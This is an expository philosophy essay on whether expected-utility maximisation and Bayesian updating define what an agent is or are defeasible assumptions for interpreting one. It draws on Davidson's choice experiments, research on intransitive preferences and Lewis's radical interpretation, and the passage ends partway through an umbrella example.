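# Expected-utility maximisation and Bayesian updating: definitions of an agent or assumptions used to interpret one

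## The two rules and two ways of reading them

Expected-utility maximisation and Bayesian updating are the central rules in the standard theory of rational choice and rational belief. Expected-utility maximisation is the rule that an agent facing uncertainty should choose an option whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by their probability. Bayesian updating, which philosophers usually call conditionalisation, is the rule that an agent who learns something new should believe each claim as strongly as they previously believed it on the supposition that the new information was true. Economists use the rules to model markets, psychologists use them to assess human judgement, and computer scientists use them to design machines that plan. Some philosophers also hope that the rules will explain what beliefs and desires are.

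These users agree far more about the formulas than about their status. Some theorists treat the rules as part of being an agent, so a person, animal or machine that breaks them is to that extent not an agent, or at least not a rational one. Others treat them as assumptions that an interpreter makes when working out what someone believes and wants, and can drop if the evidence goes against them. The two readings lead to different conclusions when someone appears to break a rule, which happens all the time.

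### One calculation for each rule

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. In the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 per cent confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, a person's credences in them should add up to 1, so someone with credence 0.8 in rain should have credence 0.2 in a dry day.

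A utility is a number for how much someone wants an outcome, all things considered. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts everything that motivates a person, from bodily cravings to moral principles, so a high utility need not mean wealth or selfish pleasure. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter on the uses of the theory, illustrates why money is a poor substitute for utility with the example of someone down to their last dollar. An even chance of $2 is worth $1 on average, but nobody should stake their last dollar on it if losing means going without food.

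The expected utility of an option is what results from weighting the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up. In the textbook's example you find a mushroom and have credence 0.8 that it is a tasty paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a deadly death cap. A good meal has utility +1, staying hungry −1 and death −100. Then:

- eating has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2;
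- not eating has expected utility 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1.

So a maximiser leaves the mushroom alone, although it is probably delicious. The rule concerns which act someone chooses, not how she arrives at it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses, against a common misunderstanding, that she could satisfy the rule through habit, instinct or a cautious upbringing just as well as through arithmetic.

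Conditionalisation also uses the credence in a hypothesis H *given* some evidence E, which is the credence in both H and E divided by the credence in E. The rule is that when you learn E and nothing more, your new credence in H should equal your old credence in H given E. The textbook's example is a litmus test. Before dipping the paper into a liquid, you have credence 0.5 that the liquid is acid. You have credence 0.5, say, that the paper will turn red, and 0.45 that both are true. Your credence in acid given red is therefore 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. When the paper turns red, your credence in acid rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

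The words "and nothing more" matter because the rule requires you to update on everything you learn. If you see red but also smell ammonium hydroxide, which is alkaline, you must update on both. Following the rule also doesn't make someone sensible if they didn't start out that way. Someone born convinced that 100 green birds on an island will be followed by a pink one will expect a pink bird after seeing 100 green ones, even though they have conditionalised perfectly.

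### What a representation theorem shows

In the mushroom case, the credences and utilities were given and the choice followed from them. An interpreter has to start from the choices, because nobody can see a credence. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to infer such numbers from choices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses holidays to illustrate how utilities can be inferred from preferences. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, since the zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. We then offer her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery ticket that wins either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then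 Bangkok has utility 3/4, because 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The inference works only if we assume that she values the ticket at its expected utility.

A representation theorem is a proof that the backward method works for anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, one of which is that they are never circular. For any such person, there are utilities, and in the stronger theorems credences too, on which she always prefers the option with the greater expected utility. These numbers are also nearly unique. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, only one set of credences fits her preferences, and the utilities can differ only in their zero point and unit.

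That gives a description on which she maximises expected utility, but the description may not be true of her mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one.

### Four uses of the same rule

Suppose that someone with the credences and utilities of the mushroom example eats the mushroom. What should we conclude?

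If the rule is a norm, she chose badly by her own standards. Thoma's *Decision Theory* adds that a standard for judging acts need not be good advice for deciding how to act. Most people may be bad at calculating expected utilities and do better with a rule of thumb.

If the rule describes how people behave, a prediction has failed. The chapter *rationality preferences and utility theory*, from a book on the methods of economics, explains that the normative model can serve a factual science once economists add the hypothesis that people are largely rational, which might be false. When enough predictions fail, a psychologist can adopt another model, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did in 1979 with prospect theory.

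If expected-utility maximisation is a definition, a person who chooses against certain credences and utilities cannot have them, because having them consists partly in choosing what maximises expected utility relative to them. If no credences and utilities fit her preferences as a whole, she has none. Thoma finds this consequence in what she calls constructivism, the view that utilities are only a convenient way of representing preferences. Realists instead take utility to measure something like strength of desire, which a person can have and fail to act on.

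If the rule is an interpretive assumption, the meal is at first evidence that the interpreter attributed the wrong credences or utilities to her. With these utilities, eating becomes the better option once her credence in the paddy straw passes about 0.98, so perhaps she can identify mushrooms well enough to be that confident. But the assumption is defeasible, meaning that it holds by default and can be overridden in a particular case. If she turns pale and says she had forgotten about death caps, the interpreter can keep the original attributions and explain the meal by her forgetfulness.

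The definitional and interpretive uses have a common origin, which is one reason they are easy to confuse. Buchak reports that for theorists who use the rule to interpret people, maximising is *constitutive* of rational action, part of what it is to act. David Lewis, who proposed a method for finding beliefs and desires from physical facts, treated the principle as close to true by definition. Buchak points out that, on this view, anyone whom the rule does not fit counts as unintelligible, yet human beings are intelligible and seem to violate the rule. She resolves the conflict by weakening the assumption. A normative theorist asks whether *all* of someone's preferences obey the rule, while an interpreter need assume only that the person more or less follows it.

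### What each reading has going for it

A definition is attractive because it is exact. Everyday talk of belief and desire is vague, and a sceptic may doubt that anything in a person corresponds to a number like 0.8. According to Meacham and Weisberg, a definition based on a representation theorem offers a way to sharpen these notions, tie them to preferences (which look easier to observe) and justify the use of numbers. It also makes results provable. If utility is defined as whatever the theorem derives from preferences, the claim that rational people maximise expected utility becomes the claim that their preferences meet the theorem's conditions, which philosophers can debate one at a time. Physics offers a respectable precedent for defining a concept by its role. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that Newton never defined mass or force separately from the laws that connect them,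 so the terms get their meaning from those laws.

If an agent must follow both rules, hardly anyone qualifies. Meacham and Weisberg mention drivers who go three miles out of their way for cheaper petrol and spend more on the extra fuel than they save, and shoppers who will cross town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. People also often fail to update as the rule requires. Suppose 2 per cent of a group have a disease, and a test detects 95 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 19 of the 117 who test positive are ill, so a positive result should leave a credence of about 0.16. Many people, including trained physicians, start with a much higher figure. Ordinary forgetting also violates conditionalisation, which never lowers a credence of 1, so someone who was once certain what she had for dinner would have to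 stay certain.

If only people who satisfy the conditions have credences and utilities, then none of these people have any, and a theory of belief and desire has no subject matter. One can still attribute credences and utilities to the shoppers by supposing that they get a special thrill from a large percentage discount. Meacham and Weisberg allow that such stories are possible, but if utility includes every impulse and bias, it is merely what remains of preference after subtracting belief. The definition also undermines the norm of maximising expected utility, because nobody can fail to maximise a utility that exists only if she maximises it. A definitional theorist might answer that the norm is to have preferences that *some* credences and utilities fit. But any option, taken on its own, maximises expected utility under some credences and utilities, so this norm never determines which option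 to choose.

The interpretive reading starts from the fact that people make mistakes. Buchak gives the example of a man who generally takes an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50 per cent chance of rain, but one day leaves it behind when he thinks rain is almost certain. Nobody would conclude that he has no preference about getting wet. Buchak proposes finding the consistent set of preferences closest to his actual ones, reading his beliefs and desires off that set, and treating the odd day as a lapse. She argues that these beliefs and desires are still his because to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, and people can aim at this and fail. Her account therefore keeps a constitutive element, since acting requires this aim, but it does not require success.

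This fits human beings better but is much less precise. Buchak lists several things "closest" might mean: fewest changes to the actual preferences, most faithful to what the person would endorse with a clear head, or most consistent with what he says. These need not agree. Her method also has difficulty with someone whose beliefs really are inconsistent, since it always produces a consistent set. Meacham and Weisberg make the related objection that everyone approximately maximises if "approximately" is understood loosely enough, and that rival psychological models approximate real choices better. This counts against the rule as a description, but less against using it as a starting point for finding out what a person thinks. An interpreter who uses it that way still has to explain when to stop using it.

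### One umbrella, two minds

The umbrella example also shows the difficulty an interpreter faces. Suppose carrying the umbrella reduces utility by 1 unit, whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home loses nothing on a dry day and more than 1 unit if it rains. The expected loss from leaving it is the probability of rain times the loss from getting wet, so a maximiser takes the umbrella when that product exceeds 1.

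A woman who takes her umbrella may expect rain and mildly dislike getting wet, with a credence of 0.8 in rain and a disutility of 2 for getting wet. Or she may expect a dry day but dread getting wet because she is carrying a watercolour, with a credence of 0.2 and a disutility of 8. The expected disutility of leaving the umbrella behind is 1.6 in both cases, so either way she would take even a heavier umbrella, as long as the disutility of carrying it was less than 1.6. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that incompatible attributions of belief and desire fit the same facts equally well.

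More facts can separate the two. Following an idea of Ramsey's, offer her a prize and let her choose whether to win it if it rains or if a fair coin lands heads. With credence 0.8 she should pick the rain, with 0.2 the coin, provided the prize is worth the same to her in any weather. (Whether choices alone can always settle such matters is in dispute.)

The interpreter also uses conditionalisation to infer her credences from what she has seen. Suppose she has read a forecast that gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, and she trusts it. If she updated on it, her credence in rain is 0.8, and taking the umbrella shows only that getting wet would be more than 1.25 times as bad for her as carrying it. With a forecast of 20 per cent, the figure would have been above 5. The interpreter did not observe her updating but assumed it to get these numbers, much as someone who reads a mercury thermometer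 assumes that mercury expands with heat. The numbers therefore cannot be cited as proof that she updates.

### Five responses to an apparent violation

One morning the woman with credence 0.8 and a disutility of 2 leaves her umbrella at home. Their product is 1.6, so she should have taken it according to the rule. An interpreter can respond in five ways.

| Response | What it would mean here | What would support it |
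|---|---|---|
| Redescribe the options or outcomes | She had a job interview, and arriving with an umbrella is a different and worse option than carrying one to the shops | She takes it on other days with the same forecast |
| Revise the attributed beliefs or desires | Her credence in rain was really 0.4, so the product was 0.8 | She turns down an even-money bet on rain |
| Record a mistake | She forgot it | She goes back for it when a neighbour reminds her |
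| Change the rule | She ranks options by their best possible outcome, and the best outcome of leaving it is a dry walk with free hands | The same pattern runs through her other choices |
| Withdraw the claim that she is an agent | The umbrella's movements bear no relation to forecasts, bets or anything she utters | No credences and utilities come close to fitting what she does |

A strict definitional reading allows fewer of these responses. An interpreter cannot record a mistake, because a non-maximiser has no utilities to fall short of, and changing the rule amounts to changing the definition of an agent. The interpreter can still redescribe, revise or withdraw, but has to rely heavily on redescription, which is the easiest response to abuse.

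Sometimes redescribing the options is plainly right. Buchak uses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to home because staying home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, so no utilities fit them, yet his reasons are clear. The cycle disappears once we treat staying home rather than visiting Rome and staying home rather than mountaineering as different options.

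Redescribing options in this way can remove any cycle from a person's preferences. If an option counts as new whenever its alternatives change, no two choices can conflict, and the rule becomes impossible to break. An interpreter who does this learns almost nothing, because the person's preferences in one setting have no bearing on her preferences in a slightly different one. Most philosophers therefore want to limit when outcomes count as different. Broome would separate two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier would separate them if the person actually prefers one, and Philip Pettit would if they differ in some property she cares about.

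How finely we should distinguish outcomes may depend on our purpose. Buchak's (2009) review of Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* discusses a doctor operating on a murderer. The doctor values "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives" differently, although they are the same event. We need to treat them as two outcomes to explain what the doctor does, but we may need to insist that they are one when judging whether the doctor ought to do it.

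Redescribing the outcomes is also an alternative to changing the rule. Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits people to care about how an option spreads its good and bad outcomes as well as about the average. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) describes the outcomes more finely, so that anyone who follows her rule counts as maximising ordinary expected value. The choices are the same under both accounts, so observing more of them will not show which account is right. An interpreter has to ask what the person thinks she is choosing between, and whether the finer description matches anything she cares about.

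## Davidson's choice experiments and the claim that consistency is built into preference

An interpreter who sees someone take an umbrella has to infer both a credence and a utility from one choice. In 1954 two Stanford philosophers, Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes, and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried to measure both experimentally. They treated expected-utility maximisation as a hypothesis that their results might refute. Twenty years later Davidson argued that no experiment could straightforwardly refute one part of it, the consistency of preferences, because a creature without consistency would have no preferences to study.

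### A die marked ZOJ and ZEJ

Moscati reconstructs the experiment in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. The experimenters hired nineteen male students and gave each $2 to gamble with. The students chose between real-money bets that could win them up to 50¢ or cost them up to 35¢.

The experimenters first needed an event that every student considered exactly as likely as not. A coin did not work because, in trial runs, students often preferred winning on heads and losing on tails to the reverse, which suggests that they thought heads more likely. So the experimenters made a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. The students did not mind which syllable won them the money, so any student who maximised expected utility had credence 0.5 in each, by the same reasoning as in Ramsey's choice between rain and a coin.

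The experimenters still had to measure the utilities. When every outcome has credence 0.5, a maximiser is indifferent between two bets exactly when the utilities of their outcomes add up to the same total. The experimenters gave losing 4¢ a utility of −1 and winning 6¢ a utility of +1, and looked for the amounts with utilities of −3, +3, −5 and +5. If they know which loss has utility −3, they can find the gain with utility +3. It is the gain that makes the subject indifferent between an even chance of that loss or that gain and an even chance of losing 4¢ or winning 6¢, because −3 + 3 = −1 + 1.

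The experimenters could not observe indifference directly, so they looked for the point at which one extra cent made a student switch from one bet to the other. This gave them bounds instead of exact values. For one student, the gain with utility +3 lay between 11¢ and 12¢. If his utility had been linear in money, that gain would have been 16¢.

They found such bounds for fifteen of the nineteen students. Ten of the fifteen returned for a second session a few days to several weeks later, and for nine of them the new results closely matched the old. In their 1957 book, *Decision Making*, the experimenters concluded that some people's utilities can be measured in suitable circumstances, and that people choose "as if" they were trying to maximise expected utility.

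"Some people" and "suitable circumstances" are important qualifications. Psychologists already knew that people distort probabilities and have trouble with complicated odds, and Moscati points out that the experimenters took account of such effects mainly to neutralise them. They used only even chances and whole cents, and they almost always offered two gambles rather than a gamble and a sure sum, in case students liked or disliked gambling itself. It is not very surprising that people facing these choices behaved much as the theory predicts. When Davidson and Suppes tried again in 1955, with seven music students and classical records as prizes, the students made so many circular choices that it was hard to rank the records, probably because the records were too similar. The method could therefore fail, and the experimenters did not take this failure to show that the students had no preferences.

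### Choices that vary at random

The students in 1954 stuck to their choices when they saw the same pair of bets again, but people often do not. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) lists five ways to deal with such inconsistency, some of which match the responses to the forgotten umbrella. A theorist can blame the person, or admit to having treated two different options, such as a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes, as the same. She can count every inconsistency as indifference, but then people would be indifferent about nearly everything. She can define preference by how often someone chooses one thing over another. Or she can build the probabilities of choice into the theory's axioms, as Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak did.

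They tested transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. A version for variable choices, *weak stochastic transitivity*, requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each to choose A over C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, the strong version requires her to choose A over C at least as often as she chooses A over B, and at least as often as she chooses B over C.

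Seventeen students from a logic class each made 319 choices over three sessions, and 107 of these choices led to a real gamble. A pilot study had suggested that students remembered their earlier answers, so the experimenters never showed anyone the same pair of bets twice. This meant they could not measure how often a student would choose A over B, so they counted cycles (choosing A over B, B over C and C over A) in 76 sets of three bets. The three pairwise choices in a set can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. Someone choosing at random would therefore produce cycles about 25 per cent of the time, while the students averaged about 10 per cent.

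By the experimenters' criterion, all seventeen students satisfied weak transitivity and fifteen satisfied the strong version. The test for weak transitivity had a 24 per cent chance of error, so the evidence about any one student was weak, but the evidence about the group was much stronger. When a student's first two choices left room for a cycle, the theory correctly predicted the third choice 82 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for predicting that the student would take the bet with the higher average payout.

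Cycles also became rarer with practice, falling from 13.4 per cent of the triples in the first session to 7.4 per cent in the third, although no bet appeared in more than one session. Davidson and Marschak suggested that the students had learned to choose transitively, or to maximise expected utility. Their suggestion is a difficulty for the view that transitivity is a precondition of having preferences, because a student who is still learning to choose transitively presumably already prefers some bets to others.

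### The argument from measurement

Davidson found the same trend in a later experiment with Merrill Carlsmith. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, quotes his account from the 1974 essay "Psychology as Philosophy". After six sessions without reward or feedback, everyone's choices were almost perfectly consistent. If Davidson took a person's real preference to be whatever she chose most often over all the sessions, there was hardly any inconsistency even at the start. A theory that treats preferences as fixed could not predict this trend, because merely making choices changed later ones. Davidson could not construct a formal theory that explained it, and he gave up experimental psychology.

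In the essay, Davidson argued that when inconsistency fades without the subjects being taught anything, as it did here, we tend to decide that it was only apparent. When someone usually chooses A over B, we may dismiss the exceptions as slips of perception or execution. He took this to show how easily we can interpret choices so that they form a rational pattern, and he argued that we have no real alternative.

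Davidson's argument starts from physical measurement. We can assign numbers to lengths only if "longer than" is transitive, as "greater than" is for numbers. If rod A is longer than rod B, and B is longer than C, then A must be longer than C. If a laboratory reported three rods that broke this rule, we would suspect that one of them had expanded, or that someone had misread the tape, long before we gave up the transitivity of length. He thought it hard even to describe an experiment that would persuade us that "heavier than" is not transitive.

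Davidson thought that preference is similar, though less extreme. Suppose we want to show that a man prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all at the same time. Each choice he makes is evidence of a preference only if he knows what he is choosing between, wants the same things as a moment ago and does not slip. A circle of choices casts doubt on these assumptions at least as much as on transitivity. Davidson did not think we could clearly say what should convince us that the man has these preferences, because we cannot make sense of attributing a preference "except against a background of coherent attitudes". He concluded that consistency is constitutive, meaning that it is a condition for applying the concepts of belief and desire to a creature at all, rather than something we discover about creatures that have beliefs and desires.

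Davidson returned to his comparison of preference with length in "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976). The philosopher Carl Hempel had treated being a rational agent as a trait that a person may or may not have. On that view, explaining an action requires an extra empirical premise that the person was a rational agent. Davidson replied that we can attribute beliefs and desires only to someone who is already largely rational.

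### How much inconsistency the argument allows

Davidson's claim concerns a person's preferences at a single time, but people make choices one after another. An interpreter can therefore always explain a cycle of choices by saying that the person changed their mind. If she does this for every cycle, no choices can violate transitivity, just as none can if she redescribes the options each time. Davidson, Suppes and Siegel noted in 1957 that it is difficult to test whether preferences have a certain structure unless they stay stable throughout the test. At that time they treated stability as a simplification.

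The argument also supports less than Davidson sometimes concluded from it. Even if we can attribute a preference only against a coherent background, it does not follow that every set of three preferences must be transitive. A man who chooses in a circle among three bets may still show a good deal of coherence by wanting more money rather than less, knowing which bet is which, and refusing a bet that is worse in every respect.

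In places Davidson seems to agree. In 1982, as Lee recounts, he proposed that a mind can have partly independent divisions, so a person's beliefs or desires can conflict as long as each division is more consistent than the whole. He added that *large* deviations from consistency begin to undermine our ability to describe someone in mental terms, which makes agency a matter of degree. But in 2001 he wrote that if transitivity fails in a single case, the entire theory is false, just as a theory of length would be if "longer than" failed to be transitive. Someone who holds both views must attribute every cycle in people's actual choices to a slip, a change of mind or a divided mind, none of which Davidson could observe in his experiments.

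### Two objections

Suppes, Davidson's former collaborator, was unconvinced. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (1985), he remarks that psychologists have investigated few things more thoroughly than transitivity. He also discusses Davidson's example of a man who chooses an apple rather than a pear. The man may prefer apples, or red things, or whatever is on his left, and Davidson thought that to find out which, we need a theory that also interprets what the man says. Suppes replies that this is an ordinary problem of experimental design. A physicist who thinks a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber has to rule out other causes, and a psychologist can likewise move the apple to the right to test whether the man is choosing by position. Davidson and Marschak had taken a similar precaution by randomising the side of the card on which each bet appeared. Suppes also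 mentions the large literature on which foods and sugar solutions animals prefer, where there is no speech to interpret.

This is a good answer to the worry about ambiguity, but it does not address the comparison with length. Davidson could say that moving the apple is informative only if the man wants the same thing on both occasions. An experimenter can assume that he does and still find out that she was wrong. A steady taste for apples explains his choices if he takes the apple wherever she puts it, but not if he takes fruit from either side in no discernible pattern.

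Lee objects to how Davidson arrived at his position. She compares the assumptions of the 1957 book to a physicist's frictionless plane. The physicist ignores friction to make the problem manageable, and puts it back when the predictions are not good enough. The book treats rationality the same way. If the predictions fail, the theorist must revise the formal model, its interpretation or both. Lee thinks Davidson should have responded to the Carlsmith experiment in this way. Instead he declared the assumptions necessary, and later added the divided mind as a somewhat ad hoc repair.

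She also argues that the Stanford method hid some of the evidence against it. Under its definition of indifference, someone who chose A over B and later B over A counted as indifferent between them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky assumed instead that people believed the probabilities stated in a problem. This left only one unknown, so they could record a switch as a reversal of preference. They found that people reverse their preferences when only the wording of a choice changes.

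Lee's history may explain why the argument appealed to Davidson, but it does not show that the argument is bad. The Carlsmith experiment refuted the assumption that preferences stay fixed, not transitivity, and Lee herself says that the growing consistency lends transitivity some support in the longer term. She argues more convincingly that Davidson had an alternative, since Kahneman and Tversky inferred preferences from choices using a different assumption. So even if interpreters must always assume something about a person's rationality, they may not always have to assume the same thing.

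### Changing preferences or circular ones

The best-known evidence on whether people have circular preferences is a 1969 experiment by Tversky. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps while the prize fell. After a pretest with eighteen students, he selected eight who seemed likely to make circular choices and offered each of them every pair of gambles twenty times. He concluded that five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity.

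In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that a violation of this kind need not involve a circular preference at all. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. It turns out that she always picks whichever is closer to the room where she has just taught, and that she teaches in a different building on each of three days:

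| Day | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Her ranking is transitive every day, and the circle appears only when the student adds up the days.

Changes of mind cannot explain every pattern of choices, and Regenwetter and colleagues show how to test whether they could explain a given one. If someone has a transitive ranking each time she chooses, then however her rankings vary, the probability of choosing A over B, plus that of choosing B over C, minus that of choosing A over C, cannot exceed 1. For the adviser the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly at the limit. Suppose someone else chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. She satisfies weak stochastic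 transitivity, but her sum is 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce her choices. With transitive rankings, she would rank A below B and B below C at most 10 per cent of the time each, so she would have to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, not 70.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, only one of the eight students showed a statistically significant violation. Of 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices, four showed a significant violation, about as many as chance would produce. They also ran their own version of Tversky's experiment, using three sets of gambles and eighteen students they had not selected in advance. Only one student failed the test, on two of the three sets. The main exception was a study of birds, in which four of the twelve birds failed.

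These results show that many apparently circular choices are compatible with transitive preferences that vary, but not that the preferences were transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of *intransitive* preferences might fit the same choices. They also assume transitivity at the start and reject it only if the data would be very improbable under that assumption, so a student with a few real cycles in their preferences could easily pass the test.

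Other researchers have compared how probable the data are under transitive models and under models that allow cycles. They found strong evidence against mixtures of transitive rankings for three of Tversky's eight students and about a quarter of the participants in four later versions of his experiment. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) review this work in *Violations of transitive preference*.

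Ranyard and colleagues also tested two explanations of how real cycles might arise. One is a rule that Tversky had proposed, on which people compare the chances of winning first and look at the prizes only if the chances are close. Suppose someone ignores differences of up to 2/24, and consider three of the gambles that Regenwetter and colleagues used:

- A gives a 7/24 chance of $28.00;
- B gives an 8/24 chance of $26.60;
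- D gives a 10/24 chance of $23.80.

He takes A over B for the bigger prize, since the chances differ by only 1/24, and B over D for the same reason, since they differ by only 2/24. But the chances of A and D differ by 3/24, so he takes D for the better chance. His preferences form a cycle, although he has not made a mistake or changed his mind. On the other explanation, people consider all differences, even small ones, and weigh the difference in chances against the difference in prizes for each pair. This can also produce cycles.

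In Tversky's data and the four later experiments, the best fit for two-thirds of the participants about whom predictions were possible was a version of one of these models that predicts violations of weak stochastic transitivity. As the case of the adviser shows, such violations are not enough to establish a real cycle. But Ranyard and colleagues also found strong evidence against the transitive models for most of the participants whose choices strongly supported a version of the weighing model that allows violations. The evidence that some people's preferences are circular is therefore fairly good, although it comes from a narrow range of gambles that Tversky designed to produce cycles, and it depends partly on the choice of statistical method.

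It also weakens the comparison with length. Psychologists have theories that predict which gambles people will prefer in a circle, and can test them against theories that assume transitive preferences, whereas nobody has a theory that predicts a circle of rods, each longer than the next. The man who ignores small differences is also easy to understand, because he wants money, knows the odds, and simplifies. No utilities can fit his preferences, but an interpreter who gives up transitivity here can still explain every choice he makes by what he believes and wants.

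## Karl: Lewis's method for finding beliefs and desires from physical facts

The man who ignores small differences in the odds plainly has beliefs and desires, although no utilities fit his preferences. Between 1974 and 1994 the philosopher David Lewis developed a theory that can account for such a man. Lewis agreed with Davidson that some rationality is part of having beliefs and desires. But he required only as much rationality as common sense attributes to people, and he came to think that an individual may lack even that, provided most people of the same kind have it.

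### The facts about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we want to know what a man called Karl believes and desires. We start out knowing everything about him as a physical system and nothing about his mind. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in him is doing and has done, and how he would have moved if other things had happened to him. Philosophers call the problem of working out his beliefs and desires from these facts radical interpretation.

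Lewis was not offering a way of getting to know people, since nobody is ever in this position. He wanted to know what makes it true that Karl believes one thing rather than another, and the investigator who knows all the physics is a way of dramatising that question. Lewis assumed that the physical facts settle Karl's attitudes as far as anything does, so two Karls who were alike in all these facts could not differ in what they believe. (He also wanted to find out what Karl's sentences mean, but he preferred to work out the attitudes first and to treat speech as one more kind of behaviour.)

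Two of the principles in the 1974 paper connect the physical facts to beliefs and desires. The Rationalization Principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires according to which that is a good thing. Lewis hoped to state this as a requirement that no other way Karl could have behaved has a greater expected utility than what he actually did.

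The Principle of Charity is that Karl should believe and want what he ought to. Lewis preferred a version that makes allowances for the life Karl has led over a cruder one that would simply give him our own opinions. Some common method of learning from experience should lead roughly from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to his. So if Karl's evidence has been misleading, a charitable interpreter will attribute false beliefs to him. Similarly, some common set of basic values should lead roughly from our beliefs to our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to his. The match can only be rough because upbringing affects how people learn and what they value, for example whether Karl has learned to beware of hasty generalisations or to like raw eel.

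### Defining beliefs by what they do

Lewis thought these principles have authority because they come from the theory that gives the words "belief" and "desire" their meaning. That theory is folk psychology, our shared understanding of how perceptions, beliefs, desires and actions usually cause one another. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, compares it to our knowledge of grammar, which we use all the time without being able to state the rules.

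Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, gives a method for turning such a theory into definitions. Suppose everyday psychology named only three mental states, L, M and N, and described how the senses produce them, how they affect one another, and what behaviour they cause. The theory would define all three at once, and M would be the second member of whichever trio of states has those causes and effects. In humans, these states are probably patterns of brain activity, but that is for science to find out.

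Lewis held that, by definition, something counts as a person's beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to everyday psychology. It is an empirical claim that nearly every human being has something that conforms, though we have so much evidence for it that we take it for granted. We could therefore discover that Karl has no beliefs, but not that human beings in general have beliefs unrelated to what they see or do.

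The definition requires people to be only as rational as everyday psychology describes them. Lewis regarded decision theory as a tidy statement of platitudes about belief, desire and choice, and he thought that everyday learning looks something like conditionalisation. But another platitude is that people overlook things and draw bad inferences. In a 1968 letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis wrote that Bayesian rationality would take enormous amounts of memory and calculation, so people take shortcuts and hope not to go too far wrong. In 1994 he rejected the idea that anyone with beliefs and desires must be "an ideally rational *homo economicus*". Everyday psychology is a theory of approximately rational people, and it can still define belief and desire.

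Lewis left a second margin for error. Even if the standards of everyday psychology were too high for human beings, states that came close enough to meeting them would still deserve to be called beliefs and desires. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, use this margin to reconcile the theory with the psychology of reasoning. Psychologists have found that people break basic rules of logic and probability more often than we would expect from common sense, but even the more pessimistic ones agree that people reason well across a fairly wide range of cases.

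### The principle of fit

In the 1974 paper, one principle covers evidence and another covers action. Lewis combined them in 1983, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals", into what he called a principle of fit. It uses a credence function P, which gives a credence for every proposition, and a utility function U, which gives a utility for every way the whole world might be. P(· | e) stands for the credences that result from conditionalising P on the evidence e. In Elliott's reconstruction, an interpreter may assign P and U to a state only if, for any evidence e that someone in the state might receive:

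- e moves them into a state to which the interpreter assigns P(· | e) and the same U;
- in that new state, they do what maximises expected utility according to P(· | e) and U.

The first condition is conditionalisation and the second is expected-utility maximisation. Taken literally, they would exclude everyone who ever makes a mistake. But Lewis introduced the principle as an oversimplified picture and listed some of its faults, such as leaving out intentions and assuming that basic desires never change. In the full theory, the principle is an idealised description of what a state *typically* does, and a state only has to come close enough to it.

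Elliott compares P and U to the numbers we use for temperatures. Some things are hotter than others, and the numbers help us keep track of this, although they aren't physically present in the things we measure. Credences and utilities likewise help us keep track of what a brain state would lead someone to do after various experiences. Lewis doubted that a real person could store anything as detailed as P and U. Assigning them is something like fitting a line to scattered points. The best line may miss many of the points, and in the same way both rules can guide the interpretation of someone who often breaks them.

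### The umbrella after a dry forecast

The principle of fit can separate the two interpretations of the woman who takes her umbrella. The first gave her a credence of 0.8 in rain and a disutility of 2 for getting wet, and the second gave her a credence of 0.2 and a disutility of 8. Carrying the umbrella has a disutility of 1 in both.

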